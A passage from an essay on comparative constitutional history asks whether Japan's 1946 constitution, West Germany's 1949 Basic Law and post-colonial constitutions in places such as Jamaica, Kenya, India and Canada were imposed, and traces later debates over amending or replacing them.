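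Most informed observers credit MacArthur, according to *Six Days to Reinvent Japan*, although others have named the emperor or Kades. The drafters explained MacArthur's motives differently. Milton Esman, one of the youngest, thought he wanted a place in history, while Kades saw a mixture of idealism and a practical wish to keep Japan neutral between the Americans and the Soviets. It is also possible that Shidehara spoke in general terms about renouncing war and MacArthur turned the sentiment into a legal ban.

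Kades's part in the wording is less disputed. He removed MacArthur's phrase about Japan's "own security" because he thought it impractical to forbid a nation to defend itself. If he had left it in, later governments would have found it much harder to justify Japan's present armed forces.

### Was it imposed?

Japanese conservatives often call the document an *oshitsuke kenpō*, or imposed constitution. They point out that foreigners wrote it in English in about a week and that ministers accepted it out of fear for the emperor. The Diet then debated it under occupation, while American censors forbade the press to mention who had written it. The Straits Times' *Over 70% say first-ever constitutional change in Japan needs broad consensus* reports that conservatives see Article 9 in particular as a humiliation imposed by the occupiers. This criticism grew stronger in the 1950s, when the details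 of the drafting became widely known.

The historians Ray Moore and Donald Robinson accept most of these facts but describe the events as a conspiracy between MacArthur's staff and the Japanese government. Elkins and colleagues adopt this view and call the story "one of collusion more than imposition". They note that Japanese ministers hid the American authorship for their own reasons and won real changes. They also note that the text drew on a Japanese liberal tradition that the Meiji Constitution had held back. In their view, a united Japanese elite could have rejected the draft.

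However, they expect that the Far Eastern Commission would then have imposed its own settlement, which might have included hanging the emperor, and this undermines the last point. The ministers seem to have colluded in carrying out a decision that they were in no position to refuse. Judged by the likely consequences of refusal, the constitution was imposed on the cabinet.

Law's claim that the voters, unlike the cabinet, wanted these changes rests on opinion data from the time. In the best-known survey, published in the Mainichi on 27 May 1946, 85 per cent of 2,000 respondents supported the emperor's new role as a symbol, and 70 per cent thought that the renunciation of war was necessary. The hostile reaction to the leaked draft in February also supports the claim.

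The Mainichi chose its respondents from the educated public, and censors had kept most of them from reading about the American role. The survey is good evidence that many people liked the constitution's contents, but it does not show how they would have felt about a text openly presented as foreign, and conservatives object to its foreign origin.

Japan also had an early chance to revise the constitution. In the *Letter from Douglas MacArthur to Prime Minister dated 3 January 1947*, MacArthur told Yoshida that the Allies wanted the Diet to review the constitution between its first and second years in force, and that they might also ask for a referendum. Yoshida's government let the opportunity pass. The presence of foreign troops weakens this as evidence of consent, but the government also left the text unchanged after the occupation ended in 1952.

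### Why nobody has amended it

An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of all members in each house of the Diet, and then a majority in a referendum. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), founded in 1955, has governed Japan for most of the time since then and has always wanted to revise the constitution. Until the 1990s, however, the Socialists and other opponents of revision consistently held more than a third of the seats. The Diet did not pass a law on how to hold a referendum until 2007.

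The LDP was also divided. Ichiro Hatoyama and Nobusuke Kishi, who led its revisionist wing, wanted Japan to have ordinary armed forces. Yoshida and his political heirs preferred to leave defence largely to the United States and concentrate on the economy. According to a Library of Congress study, the constitution also did LDP politicians little harm, since they had built a way of making policy within it that suited them. Yasuhiro Nakasone, who had campaigned for revision for much of his career, played down the issue as prime minister in the 1980s.

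Elkins and colleagues explain the constitution's stability as a bargain. In 1946 each side got what it most wanted. The left, which feared a return to militarism, got Article 9, and the right kept the emperor. The Socialists could not remove the emperor or rewrite the economic provisions, and they might have lost Article 9 in a new constitution, so they did better by defending the existing one.

The amendment rules alone would explain why the text is unchanged, since a party with a third of the seats can block a change for any reason. The bargain does more to explain why losing parties kept to the constitution at all. The most serious test came in 1960, when Kishi, as prime minister, pushed a revised security treaty with the United States through the Diet while the opposition was absent. Huge protests followed and Kishi resigned. Elkins and colleagues treat this as citizens enforcing their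 constitution, but they succeeded only in part, because the treaty stayed in force.

Attempts to reach agreement on a revision also failed. The Diet created a Commission on the Constitution in 1956, but the Socialists refused to take part, and after several years the members still could not agree on whether revision was necessary. The commission's chairman, the legal scholar Kenzo Takayanagi, wrote to MacArthur and concluded that Shidehara had proposed Article 9.

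### Change without amendment

Successive governments changed what Article 9 means in practice without changing its text. In 1954 Japan founded the Self-Defense Forces, arguing that the ban on "war potential" did not cover the minimum needed for self-defence. From the 1990s it sent them abroad on peacekeeping and other missions. In July 2014 the cabinet of Shinzo Abe, Kishi's grandson, declared that Japan could also use force when another country with which it had close ties came under attack, if the attack threatened Japan's survival. The Diet passed laws allowing this in 2015, despite large protests.

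Law counts this as constitutional change in all but form and thinks it removed much of the pressure for amendment. He also describes some provisions as "zombies" that officials still formally respect but that no longer have any real function.

The political scientist Shiro Sakaiya is more worried by the same history. His article *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (2026), which appears in a fuller Japanese version as *日本の憲法論議*, describes how the public doubted each new step beforehand and came to accept it afterwards. In a 2022 Asahi Shimbun survey, 78 per cent of respondents thought the Self-Defense Forces did not violate the constitution, and 14 per cent thought they did. When the Yomiuri Shimbun asked in 2026 what to do about Article 9, 38 per cent wanted to amend it, 43 per cent wanted to keep dealing with it through interpretation, and only 12 per cent wanted the government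 to observe the text strictly.

These figures complicate Law's picture of voters who protect the pacifist provisions from their leaders. Voters have protected the text, or at least have not been eager to change it, but most have accepted policies that it seems to forbid. Sakaiya cites the constitutional scholar Naoki Kobayashi's 1968 warning that Article 9 could remain in the text but lose its meaning. Sakaiya therefore suggests that people who want the constitution to limit the government might have reason to support an amendment that sets out what the armed forces may do and who controls them.

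### The drafts of 2005 and 2012

The Socialist vote collapsed in the 1990s. In November 2005 the LDP published a full draft constitution, which would have given Japan an openly acknowledged military but kept most of the 1946 text. Other parties had begun to offer their own proposals. In 2008, Elkins and colleagues concluded that the old balance had "fallen apart" and that some reform of its central bargain was likely within a few years.

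The LDP's next draft, in April 2012, was more ambitious. It would have made the emperor head of state, created a "National Defense Force", given the cabinet emergency powers and let a simple majority in each house propose an amendment. It also deleted the article containing the sentence on the "age-old struggle of man to be free", which Matsumoto had tried to remove in 1946.

After the 2016 upper-house election, parties open to revision held two-thirds of the seats in both houses, but no amendment followed, so the Socialist veto cannot have been the only obstacle. These parties wanted different amendments, and Komeito, the LDP's coalition partner, was reluctant to touch Article 9. By 2018 the LDP had scaled back its plans to four proposals, the main one being to keep the existing text of Article 9 and add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces.

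### The attempt of 2026

The obstacles are now smaller. Komeito left the coalition in October 2025, and the LDP's new partner, the Japan Innovation Party, wants a more radical revision than the LDP does. In February 2026 the LDP won more than two-thirds of the lower house on its own. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *마이니치 “중의원 의원 83%가 평화헌법 개정에 찬성”* reports that about 83 per cent of the elected members favoured revising Article 9 in a Mainichi survey. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her party in April that "the time has come". She wants a proposal in sight by the next party convention, which the LDP has since brought forward to February 2027.

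The upper house remains an obstacle because the coalition lacks even a simple majority there and needs opposition votes. The parties have made little progress. The governing parties also disagree about Article 9, as Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) explains. The LDP would keep every word of the article and add a new one on the Self-Defense Forces, while the Japan Innovation Party would delete the ban on armed forces and establish a national defence force.

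Takaichi has said she would put an emergency clause and a change to upper-house constituencies ahead of Article 9, according to *평화 헌법 9조 지켜라*, a report for the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (명, 2026).

Public support for amendment depends a good deal on the question. In the Yomiuri's 2026 survey, reported in Asia Today's *日국민 개헌 찬성 57%*, 57 per cent favoured amending the constitution, and 60 per cent supported the LDP's proposed clause on the Self-Defense Forces. But 80 per cent saw no need to change the paragraph that renounces war, and respondents split almost evenly on changing the paragraph that bans armed forces. In a Kyodo News poll, 73 per cent wanted the Diet to seek a broad consensus that included parties wary of amendment.

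Few voters consider constitutional amendment urgent. In a survey by the Asahi and the University of Tokyo, 1 per cent named the constitution as the issue they most wanted politicians to address. The broadcaster NHK found that 52 per cent wanted the Diet to put other issues first, while 24 per cent wanted it to prioritise the constitution. Sakaiya concludes that people may support the clause if the Diet puts it to them, but are not asking for it.

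The argument about imposition has also changed. Takaichi says the Japanese people themselves should now initiate a revision, and on 4 November an LDP lawmaker, Tsuneo Kitamura, told an upper-house commission that it was "extremely abnormal" that voters had never had a say on the question. Japanese voters have indeed never voted on the constitution. His opponents answered that the constitution's principles are universal and that revision is not a public priority, according to *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

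Many people who want to amend the constitution also value it. In the Yomiuri Shimbun's *Yomiuri Poll* (2025), 85 per cent of respondents said they appreciated the constitution's role in society, and 60 per cent favoured an amendment. As of late November 2026, the constitution had not been amended since the emperor promulgated it eighty years earlier.

### The five questions

1. **Who drafted the text?** American officers wrote it in about a week, with some ideas from private Japanese drafts. Japanese officials and the Diet then revised it.
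2. **What could nobody on the receiving side negotiate?** The emperor had to lose his political power, the people had to become sovereign, and Japan had to renounce war.
3. **Who could refuse, and at what cost?** The cabinet could, but it risked the emperor's trial and a harsher settlement from the other Allies. The public never had an opportunity to refuse.
4. **Who ratified it?** Both houses of the Diet did, under the Meiji amendment procedure and during the occupation, without a referendum.
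5. **How easily could the people change it later?** No part is beyond amendment, and no foreign power has had a veto since 1952. The Diet can propose a change only with two-thirds of each house, which no proposal has yet obtained.

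## How far did the Allies shape West Germany's Basic Law, and why did Germans come to embrace it?

In Japan, the American occupiers wrote a constitution in secret and let Japanese ministers present it as their own. In western Germany, the occupying powers told German politicians to write one, set some general conditions, and then spent months arguing about whether the draft met them. The drafters meant the Basic Law (*Grundgesetz*) of 1949 to last only until Germany reunited, but it is still the country's constitution.

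By the summer of 1948 the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin, and the United States, Britain and France had decided to form a state out of their three occupation zones. The zones already contained eleven regional states, or Länder, with elected parliaments and premiers.

### What the Allies asked for

On 1 July 1948 the three military governors, Lucius Clay for the United States, Brian Robertson for Britain and Pierre Koenig for France, gave the state premiers three papers known as the Frankfurt Documents. The premiers were to convene a constituent assembly by 1 September (German History in Documents and Images, *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone*, 1948). The assembly had to draft a democratic, federal constitution that protected the states, gave the centre "adequate authority" and guaranteed individual rights. Each state would then hold a referendum,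 and the constitution would take effect once two-thirds of the states had approved it.

The documents left open the form of government, the powers of the head of state, the second chamber and the economic system. But according to Birke (1995), in *Britain's Influence on the West German Constitution*, the three governments had agreed two months earlier on a "Letter of Advice" that gave the military governors more detailed instructions. It strongly recommended a second chamber to represent the states and a strict separation between federal and state taxes. The Germans did not know about the letter, and Clay later admitted that they had never received adequate information about what the Allies had agreed. The Germans therefore believed they were free to decide questions on which the Allies already had firm views.

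### A constitution under another name

The premiers feared that a full constitution for the west would make the division of Germany permanent. They met in Koblenz from 8 to 10 July, and their reply, *The “Koblenz Decisions” of the West German Minister Presidents* (German History in Documents and Images, 1948), accepted the task but proposed that a "Parliamentary Council" chosen by the state parliaments, rather than a constituent assembly, draft a "basic law" for administering the western zones. They also dropped the referendum. A real constitution would have to wait for a solution for all of Germany and the return of enough sovereignty.

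The Americans and the British objected, but the premiers eventually got their way on all three points. The French in the Netherlands and the Americans in Haiti had wanted a popular vote to make their constitutions look legitimate. The occupiers in Germany also asked for a referendum, but the German politicians refused to hold one.

They wanted the procedure itself to show that the Basic Law was provisional, and they feared a public fight over it. Normative Orders' *Die Frankfurter Dokumente* (2024) suggests that this fear may have been unnecessary, citing a poll from the summer of 1948 in which about 95 per cent of respondents would rather live in a free, democratic West Germany than under communist rule. But the pollsters asked about two political systems, and people who rejected communism could still have disliked a particular constitution.

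Robertson, who came to oppose a referendum too, was less confident. He expected Communists, the far right and Catholic bishops unhappy about the rules on schools to campaign against the text or urge people to abstain. The yes vote might then be no more than 60 per cent of the electorate, and he was sure Soviet propaganda would exploit such a result.

### The drafters

About thirty-five delegates met from 10 to 23 August 1948 at Herrenchiemsee, on an island in a Bavarian lake, to prepare a first draft. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist who advised the American military government, found that the draft met every general condition the Allies had set in July, according to an *Editorial Note* by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Germans had already written federal constitutions with lists of rights in 1849 and 1919, and the delegates wanted both features for their own reasons,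 not mainly to obey the Allies.

The Parliamentary Council opened in Bonn on 1 September. The Social Democrats (SPD) and the Christian Democrats (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU) each had 27 of the 65 votes, so each had an interest in a text the other could accept. Konrad Adenauer of the CDU presided over the Council, and Carlo Schmid of the SPD chaired its main committee.

The Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, had collapsed in 1933, and the Council wanted to correct the weaknesses of its constitution. It made the president much less powerful. It also allowed parliament to remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, which stops parties that agree on nothing else from combining to bring down a government. The rights in the Basic Law bind parliament and the courts directly. Elisabeth Selbert, a German delegate, proposed the clause that gives men and women equal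 rights and won its adoption after two defeats in committee and widespread public protest.

Allied liaison officers followed the work closely. The British officer, R. A. A. Chaput de Saintonge, gathered information at dinners and cocktail parties. Adenauer complained that Council members often misunderstood what Allied officials told them at these events, and asked for written statements instead.

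### The dispute over money

The most serious conflict was about taxes. In their instructions, the Allies assumed that the federation and the states would each raise and spend their own money, because a state that depends on the centre for funds has little independence. France and the United States also saw a weak central government as protection against a future German threat. Most of the Council wanted similar living standards across the country, which required common tax rules and transfers from richer to poorer states. The Council proposed to protect the states through the Bundesrat, a chamber of state governments that would have to approve tax laws affecting them.

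In November 1948 the Allies sent the Council a memorandum that repeated much of the Letter of Advice without naming it. The main committee treated the memorandum as a commentary and resolved, with only the Communist member opposed, to continue its work as representatives of the German people. On 10 February 1949 it submitted a draft that kept the disputed financial clauses.

The governors discussed the draft on 16 February. Murphy (1949), in *The United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Assistant Secretary*, reported that Clay thought they could probably get what they wanted only "by dictating it". Clay was prepared to have no West German government at all if the Germans insisted on the disputed provisions. Koenig agreed with Clay's criticisms. Robertson replied that the draft was a compromise the two big parties had reached with great difficulty, and that if the Allies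 broke it up, the SPD might turn against the constitution and defeat it in the states it controlled.

On 2 March the governors presented a list of changes. In their statement, reproduced in *Amendments to the Basic Law Proposed by the Three Military Governors*, they offered to overlook some of the differences from their November memorandum, but they still wanted narrower federal powers and no sharing of taxes between states. A British minister told the House of Commons that the federation could legislate on the ownership of industry only in limited cases, such as where a single state clearly could not do so (Hansard, 1949). The SPD hoped to nationalise heavy industry, which the British Labour government favoured and Clay opposed.

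The Council conceded very little, and the Allied governments gave way before their generals did. On 8 April the three foreign ministers agreed in Washington on a conciliatory message about finance but let the governors decide when to deliver it. Clay held it back because he wanted the SPD to make concessions first. Robertson privately told Schmid and another SPD negotiator roughly what it contained. On 20 April the SPD leadership under Kurt Schumacher publicly rejected the Allied demands. The Allies delivered the message two days later, so the SPD appeared to have made them back down. Adenauer, who had been urging compromise without knowing about the message, felt tricked.

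The two sides reached an agreement on 25 April. The federation could legislate where legal or economic unity required it, and the Basic Law allowed both transfers between states and federal grants to poorer ones. Robertson reported that the formula on legislation gave the Germans "all they can want". Chaput de Saintonge thought Clay's pressure had backfired, because the final text was less federal than the draft he had attacked.

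Birke used only British files, which probably show British diplomacy at its best. Even so, the sequence of drafts and demands makes it hard to argue that the Allies dictated the Basic Law. They ruled out a centralised state from the beginning, and their interventions affected the balance between the German parties, but they got only part of what they wanted on the issue they fought over hardest.

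Saunders (2020), in *Constitutionalism as Postwar International Law*, describes a different kind of influence, arguing that the Allies gave up the idea of removing the economic basis of German aggression in favour of federal government, supervised drafting and economic growth. This may describe Allied policy well, but the Basic Law itself left open how the economy would be organised. Article 15 allows parliament to nationalise land and industry, and the parties that wanted to use it lost the first elections.

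### Approval and a refusal

The Parliamentary Council adopted the Basic Law on 8 May 1949, by 53 votes to 12. Six of the eight CSU delegates voted no. NRW Magazin (2024) explains that the party thought the text gave the states too little independence, and that it was also trying to hold off the new Bavaria Party, which was popular in much of Bavaria.

The governors approved the text on 12 May, in a letter printed in German History in Documents and Images' *Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer* (1949). They praised it but made several reservations:

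- The federation could not use its emergency police powers until the occupation authorities approved.
- Berlin could send representatives to the new parliament, but they could not vote and the federation could not govern the city.
- Most state boundaries had to stay as they were until a peace treaty.
- The Allies would watch the federation's wide administrative powers for signs of "excessive concentration of authority".

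Ten state parliaments then approved the Basic Law. Bavaria's rejected it by 101 votes to 63 but, as Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Frankfurt Documents* notes, passed another resolution recognising it as valid. Since approval by two-thirds of the states was enough, the Bavarians could vote against the text without preventing the creation of West Germany or having to leave it. The Basic Law took effect on 23 May.

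### The Occupation Statute

The new state was not sovereign. The powers the Allies kept under the Occupation Statute, which they wrote and put into force in September 1949, included foreign affairs, disarmament, reparations and controls on the industrial Ruhr region. They could block German laws, and no amendment to the Basic Law could take effect without their approval. They could also take back full authority in an emergency. In the Frankfurt Documents, the Allies had promised to publish the statute when they approved the constitution, so that Germans would know they were accepting both.

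The Allies loosened these controls in 1951 and ended the statute on 5 May 1955, as West Germany joined NATO. Their veto over amendments had lasted less than six years. They kept their rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole until 1990.

### A temporary constitution

The 1949 preamble, quoted in Klett's *Aus dem Grundgesetz vom 23. Mai 1949*, describes the Basic Law as a new order "für eine Übergangszeit" (for a transitional period). It says the makers of the Basic Law also acted for the Germans who could not take part, and it calls on the whole German people to complete the country's unity.

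The Basic Law provided two routes to unity. Under Article 23, it applied for the time being in the western states, and other parts of Germany could join by accession. The Saarland, which France had kept separate, did so in 1957. Under Article 146, the Basic Law would lapse when a constitution freely chosen by the German people came into force.

### The choice in 1990

The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. The following spring, a working group of the Round Table, where East Germany's opposition groups negotiated with the old regime, drafted a new constitution. It included rights to work and housing and provided for popular votes. By the time the group finished, East Germans had elected a new parliament. Most of its members preferred to join the Federal Republic, and the parliament never took up the draft.

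Supporters of accession under Article 23 mainly argued that unification was urgent. Thousands of East Germans were moving west every week, the East German economy was failing, and nobody knew how long Mikhail Gorbachev would stay in power in Moscow and remain willing to accept unification. Accession would also let the Federal Republic keep its treaties and memberships, while a new constitution could reopen all of them. Many West Germans saw no reason to risk a constitution that had worked for forty years.

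Supporters of Article 146 answered that the Basic Law had promised Germans a decision on their constitution, which they had never voted on. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a union based on the strength of the West German currency would have little civic foundation. He thought Easterners would be joining someone else's state, when a referendum could have made them joint founders of a new one.

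The election of 18 March 1990 is the best evidence of what East Germans wanted. Turnout was about 93 per cent, and the conservative alliance that campaigned for rapid unification won 48 per cent. Alliance 90, formed by several of the civil rights groups behind the 1989 protests, got less than 3 per cent. In August the East German parliament voted 294 to 62 to join West Germany. East Germans could therefore have refused the Basic Law, at an economic cost but without facing an occupying army. But many were probably voting for the West German mark and for unity, and few can have thought much about the constitution that came with them.

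Unification took effect on 3 October 1990. The two governments repealed the old Article 23 and reworded the preamble, which now ends by stating that the Basic Law applies to the entire German people. As a concession to those who wanted a new constitution, they kept Article 146 in an amended form, so the German people may still replace the Basic Law with a constitution of their choice. A joint commission of the two chambers considered wider reforms from 1992, but proposals for national referendums fell short of the required two-thirds majority. Parliament made only modest changes in 1994.

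### From indifference to pride

Most West Germans took little interest in the Basic Law when it was new. In a March 1949 poll by the Allensbach Institute, only 21 per cent said they were very interested in the future constitution, while 33 per cent were moderately interested and 40 per cent did not care. Two years later Allensbach asked when in the twentieth century things had gone best for Germany. Forty-five per cent chose the empire before 1914, 42 per cent chose the Nazi years before the war, and only 2 per cent chose the present. By 1963 a clear majority chose the present.

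The American political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba surveyed five countries for *The Civic Culture* (1963), interviewing Germans in 1959. They asked people what they were most proud of about their country and let them answer freely. Seven per cent of West Germans named their political institutions, compared with 85 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of the British. A third named the economy. Almond and Verba concluded that Germans were well informed about politics and voted in large numbers but felt little attachment to the system. When researchers asked a similar question in 1978, 31 per cent named political institutions.

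In the 1988 German General Social Survey, about half of West Germans picked the Basic Law as a source of pride. But respondents chose up to three items from a list, and it is easier to recognise the Basic Law on a list than to think of it unprompted. The rise from 7 to 31 per cent is therefore better evidence of a change in attitudes than the later rise to about half.

In the 1990s, easterners chose the Basic Law much less often than westerners did on the same list question, and they were also less satisfied with how democracy worked. The gap has lasted. The Leipzig Authoritarianism Study of 2024, a long-running survey of political attitudes, distinguishes between democracy as an idea, as the constitution lays it down, and as it works in practice. About nine in ten Germans supported the idea, but only about four in ten were satisfied with the practice, with an even lower share in the east.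 Support for democracy as the constitution lays it down was between the two. People can respect a constitution and still think badly of the governments it produces, but few surveys measure these attitudes separately.

### Constitutional patriotism

The political scientist Dolf Sternberger gave this attachment its best-known name, constitutional patriotism (*Verfassungspatriotismus*), in a 1979 newspaper essay for the Basic Law's thirtieth anniversary. He wrote that West Germans lived in only part of a nation but had a whole constitution. He thought patriotism had originally meant loyalty to a free political order and had become tied to the nation only later. After a decade of left-wing terrorism, he wanted citizens who would defend the state and its laws against their enemies.

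Habermas took up the term "constitutional patriotism" in 1986, during a public quarrel among historians about whether Germans could treat the Nazi regime as comparable to other dictatorships and return to a more ordinary national pride. He argued that it was the only patriotism that would not cut Germany off from the West. He thought people should be loyal to universal principles of democracy and human rights, which each country has to interpret through its own history, including Auschwitz in Germany's case. He also expected constitutional patriots to criticise their institutions on the basis of those principles, while Sternberger had put more weight on defending the institutions.

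In *Constitutional Patriotism* (2007), Jan-Werner Müller tried to separate constitutional patriotism from its German setting. In his account, citizens are attached to the idea of sharing a political space on fair terms with people they regard as free and equal. They express this through a "constitutional culture", a continuing argument about what their principles require. This attachment can include shame and anger as well as pride.

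Critics object that such principles are too thin to bind people to a particular country. The British philosopher David Miller argues that support for liberal principles distinguishes a liberal from a fascist but cannot explain why a political community's borders should be in one place rather than another. Unification is a difficult case for constitutional patriots because West Germans paid enormous sums to rebuild East Germany but did not do the same for Poland or Czechoslovakia, which were also becoming democracies. National feeling must explain much of the difference. Müller replies that constitutional patriotism is a theory of how citizens should relate to each other within a state, and was never meant to settle its borders. The reply is fair, but it implies that a constitution needs something else to define who its people are.

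Others think prosperity won Germans over and the constitution got the credit. The 1959 survey supports them, since Germans were proud of the economy long before they were proud of their institutions. Lower satisfaction in the east, where unification brought mass unemployment, is also consistent with this. But pride in political institutions kept growing in the 1970s, when growth slowed and unemployment rose. Prosperity probably gave the Basic Law time to win support, which then outlasted the boom.

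The constitution also gave people reasons to use it. Since 1951 anyone who believes a public authority has violated their basic rights has been able to complain to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 1961 the court stopped Adenauer, by then chancellor, from setting up a federally controlled television company, after several states sued him for invading their powers. He accepted the ruling. The theory of self-enforcement predicts this, because the states had something to protect and a public way to show that the government had broken the rules. In December 2024 parliament wrote the court's basic structure into the Basic Law, so that a future government could not weaken the court with a simple majority.

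### The five questions

1. **Who drafted the text?** German politicians and experts did, whom the state governments and parliaments had chosen. The Allies commented on the drafts and pressed for changes.
2. **What could nobody on the receiving side negotiate?** The Germans had to accept democracy, a federal structure, basic rights and the Allies' reserved powers. They could bargain over the details of federalism, and did so successfully.
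3. **Who could refuse, and at what cost?** The Parliamentary Council could, at the cost of delaying a West German state and prolonging military government. Bavaria did refuse and suffered no penalty. East Germany's elected parliament could have rejected accession in 1990.
4. **Who ratified it?** Ten of the eleven state parliaments did, after the military governors had approved the text. The Germans have never voted on it in a referendum.
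5. **How easily could the people change it later?** Amendments needed Allied approval until 1955. They require two-thirds of both chambers, and parliament has passed more than sixty amending laws. Article 79 forbids changes to the federal structure, human dignity and the basic principles of democracy, but Article 146 lets the people adopt a new constitution.

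## Were the constitutions that departing colonial powers left behind imposed?

West German politicians could resist the Allies because the Allies wanted a West German state too. Politicians in the colonies gained a similar advantage from the late 1950s, when Britain and France had decided to leave most of their empires. But colonial rule would continue until the two sides agreed on a constitution, so local leaders also had a reason to accept terms they disliked.

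### How Britain made a constitution for a new state

The colonial secretary usually invited the colony's political parties to a conference in London, often at Lancaster House. The conference agreed a list of terms, which government lawyers turned into a legal text, borrowing from earlier constitutions. Parliament then passed an act granting independence, and the constitution usually took effect through an Order in Council, which the monarch issues on the advice of ministers. Robinson, in *The Caribbean’s Dyadic Constitutions*, notes that during the twentieth century lawyers drafted or finalised more written constitutions in London than anywhere else.

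The constitutions were also fairly standard in content. According to *Constitutionalism in Belize*, they provided for a representative of the Queen as head of state, at least one elected chamber and a cabinet answerable to it. Unlike Britain's constitution, they were supreme written texts with entrenched bills of rights.

Jamaica's leaders did much of the work on their constitution at home. Meeks, in *Questioning Westminster*, points to a January 1962 speech in which the premier, Norman Manley, presented the constitution's main features to Jamaica's House of Representatives. The London conference followed in February, and Jamaica became independent on 6 August.

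The two main parties faced an election that either could lose, and they worried about a smaller third party. According to *Formal Amendment Rules and Constitutional Endurance*, a study of Caribbean constitutions, they therefore wrote the office of Leader of the Opposition into the constitution and required a two-thirds majority in both houses to change it. The prime minister chooses thirteen of the twenty-one senators and the Leader of the Opposition chooses eight. Two-thirds of the Senate is fourteen, so a government needs at least one opposition senator to pass a change to an entrenched clause there. If the Senate rejects the change, the government can put it to the voters, but the change then needs three-fifths or two-thirds of the vote.

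Stanley de Smith, a constitutional scholar who advised the British government, thought such rigidity was normal. Politicians who did not expect to hold power after independence distrusted those who did, and constitutions that were hard to amend were "the price of their acquiescence".

In Kenya, a rival to the majority party, KANU, wanted strong regional governments. This party, KADU, represented smaller ethnic groups and hoped the regions would protect them. KANU opposed the idea and accepted it at the London talks only to avoid delaying independence, which came in December 1963. By the end of 1964, KADU had dissolved itself, its members had joined the government, and Parliament had turned Kenya into a republic with a powerful president and weak regions.

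Zimbabwe's leaders accepted harder terms in 1979. The constitution agreed at Lancaster House reserved twenty of the hundred lower-house seats for white voters for seven years, and for ten years it prevented the government from taking most farmland without prompt compensation. The guerrilla leaders nearly walked out over land, but Britain was prepared to settle with their rivals instead. Zimbabwe abolished the white seats in 1987 and changed the land clause in 1990, almost as soon as the time limits allowed.

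France showed its colonies that refusing its terms could bring reprisals. In September 1958 the colonies voted on the constitution of the Fifth Republic, which offered them self-government within a community led by France. More than nine in ten voters in Guinea said no. Guinea became independent within days, but France cut off its aid and recalled its officials, who took or destroyed equipment and files.

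### Who was allowed a referendum

Britain did not always trust the leaders it handed power to. From 1967 six islands or island groups in the eastern Caribbean governed themselves as "associated states", and Britain kept control of defence and foreign affairs. To end this arrangement, an island needed the support of two-thirds of its elected legislators and two-thirds of the votes in a referendum, while Britain could end it with six months' notice and an Order in Council.

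Opposition parties on several islands asked for a referendum before independence. Britain refused, even in Grenada, where the premier, Eric Gairy, had a secret police force that beat up his opponents. A British report on Dominica called a referendum "a rather blunt instrument" for complex constitutional issues, and said few governments would be confident of winning two-thirds of the vote.

Yet all six independence constitutions require a referendum for important amendments, and those of Grenada, Antigua and St Vincent require a two-thirds majority. *Formal Amendment Rules and Constitutional Endurance* attributes this to Britain's distrust of the islands' leaders, and concludes that Britain meant to prevent future majorities from changing the British system of government. The rule did not protect Grenada's constitution in 1979, when the opposition seized power in a coup and suspended it. It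 returned only after the American invasion of 1983.

### Why the legal chain mattered

Around 1960 Kenneth Wheare, an Oxford constitutional scholar, predicted that former colonies would soon replace constitutions that owed their force to the British Parliament. He thought they wanted autochthony, meaning a constitution whose legal authority is rooted in the country itself. Such a constitution can still borrow heavily from abroad, as India's did from the Government of India Act, a British statute of 1935.

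Swaminathan (2013), in *India's benign constitutional revolution*, explains the difficulty using the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen's theory. In this theory, a law is valid because a higher law authorises it, and the chain ends in a basic norm that everyone in the legal system has to presuppose. If an Indian court traced the constitution's validity to a British act that authorised Indians to write it, the chain would end at Westminster. A colony therefore can't lawfully leave the empire's legal system, since each lawful step adds a link to the same chain. The United States broke the chain by revolution, but a country that gained independence by statute had to do so by deliberately breaking the law.

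According to Swaminathan, lawyers in countries that already governed themselves had two reasons to care whether their constitution's legal authority came from Britain. A parliament that had granted independence could in theory repeal the grant, and although nobody expected this, the founders did not want to depend on British restraint. They also did not want "We the People" to rest on a gift from the Crown.

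The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a former colony needs no illegal act to gain its own legal system. It has one once its courts and officials accept the constitution as supreme without looking to Westminster. Sir Hugh Springer, a governor-general of Barbados, expressed a similar idea when he said that the constitution came from Britain but "a dozen generations of Barbadians have made it their own", a remark McIntosh quotes in *Making Our Constitutions Our Own*.

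### Four ways to end the chain

An Irish assembly and the British Parliament had both enacted Ireland's 1922 constitution. Irish judges traced its authority to the assembly, and British lawyers to Parliament. In 1937 Éamon de Valera's government bypassed the amendment procedure and put a new constitution to a plebiscite, in which about 57 per cent of voters approved it. The Irish also repealed the British act of 1922, which they had no power to do under British law.

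**India, 1950.** The Indian Independence Act of 1947 required the governor-general to assent to the new constitution in the name of the Crown. The Constituent Assembly deliberately did not ask him to. Article 395 of the constitution also repealed the Independence Act, the legal source of the assembly's power. Swaminathan calls both steps planned procedural errors. The assembly's claim to speak for the people had a weakness too, because provincial legislators had chosen its members and most adults could not vote for those legislators.

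In Ceylon, a coalition won the 1970 election after asking for a mandate to write a new constitution. Members of parliament then met as a constituent assembly in a different building, to show that they were not using the powers Britain had given them. Their 1972 constitution turned Ceylon into the Republic of Sri Lanka.

Canadian politicians left the power to amend their constitution in London until 1982 because the federal government and the provinces could not agree on a Canadian procedure. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that the federal government could legally ask Britain to change the constitution without the provinces' consent, but that constitutional convention required substantial provincial support. Nine provinces then agreed, but Quebec did not. At Canada's request, the British Parliament passed the Canada Act, which ended its own power to legislate for Canada and brought in the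 Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

On Kelsen's theory, Canada's constitution still owes its validity to a British statute. This seems to have made no practical difference.

### Did the break change anything?

In Ireland and India, the illegal steps themselves changed little, because both countries already controlled their own governments. Canada changed a great deal in 1982, but the change came from the Charter, which lets courts strike down laws that violate rights.

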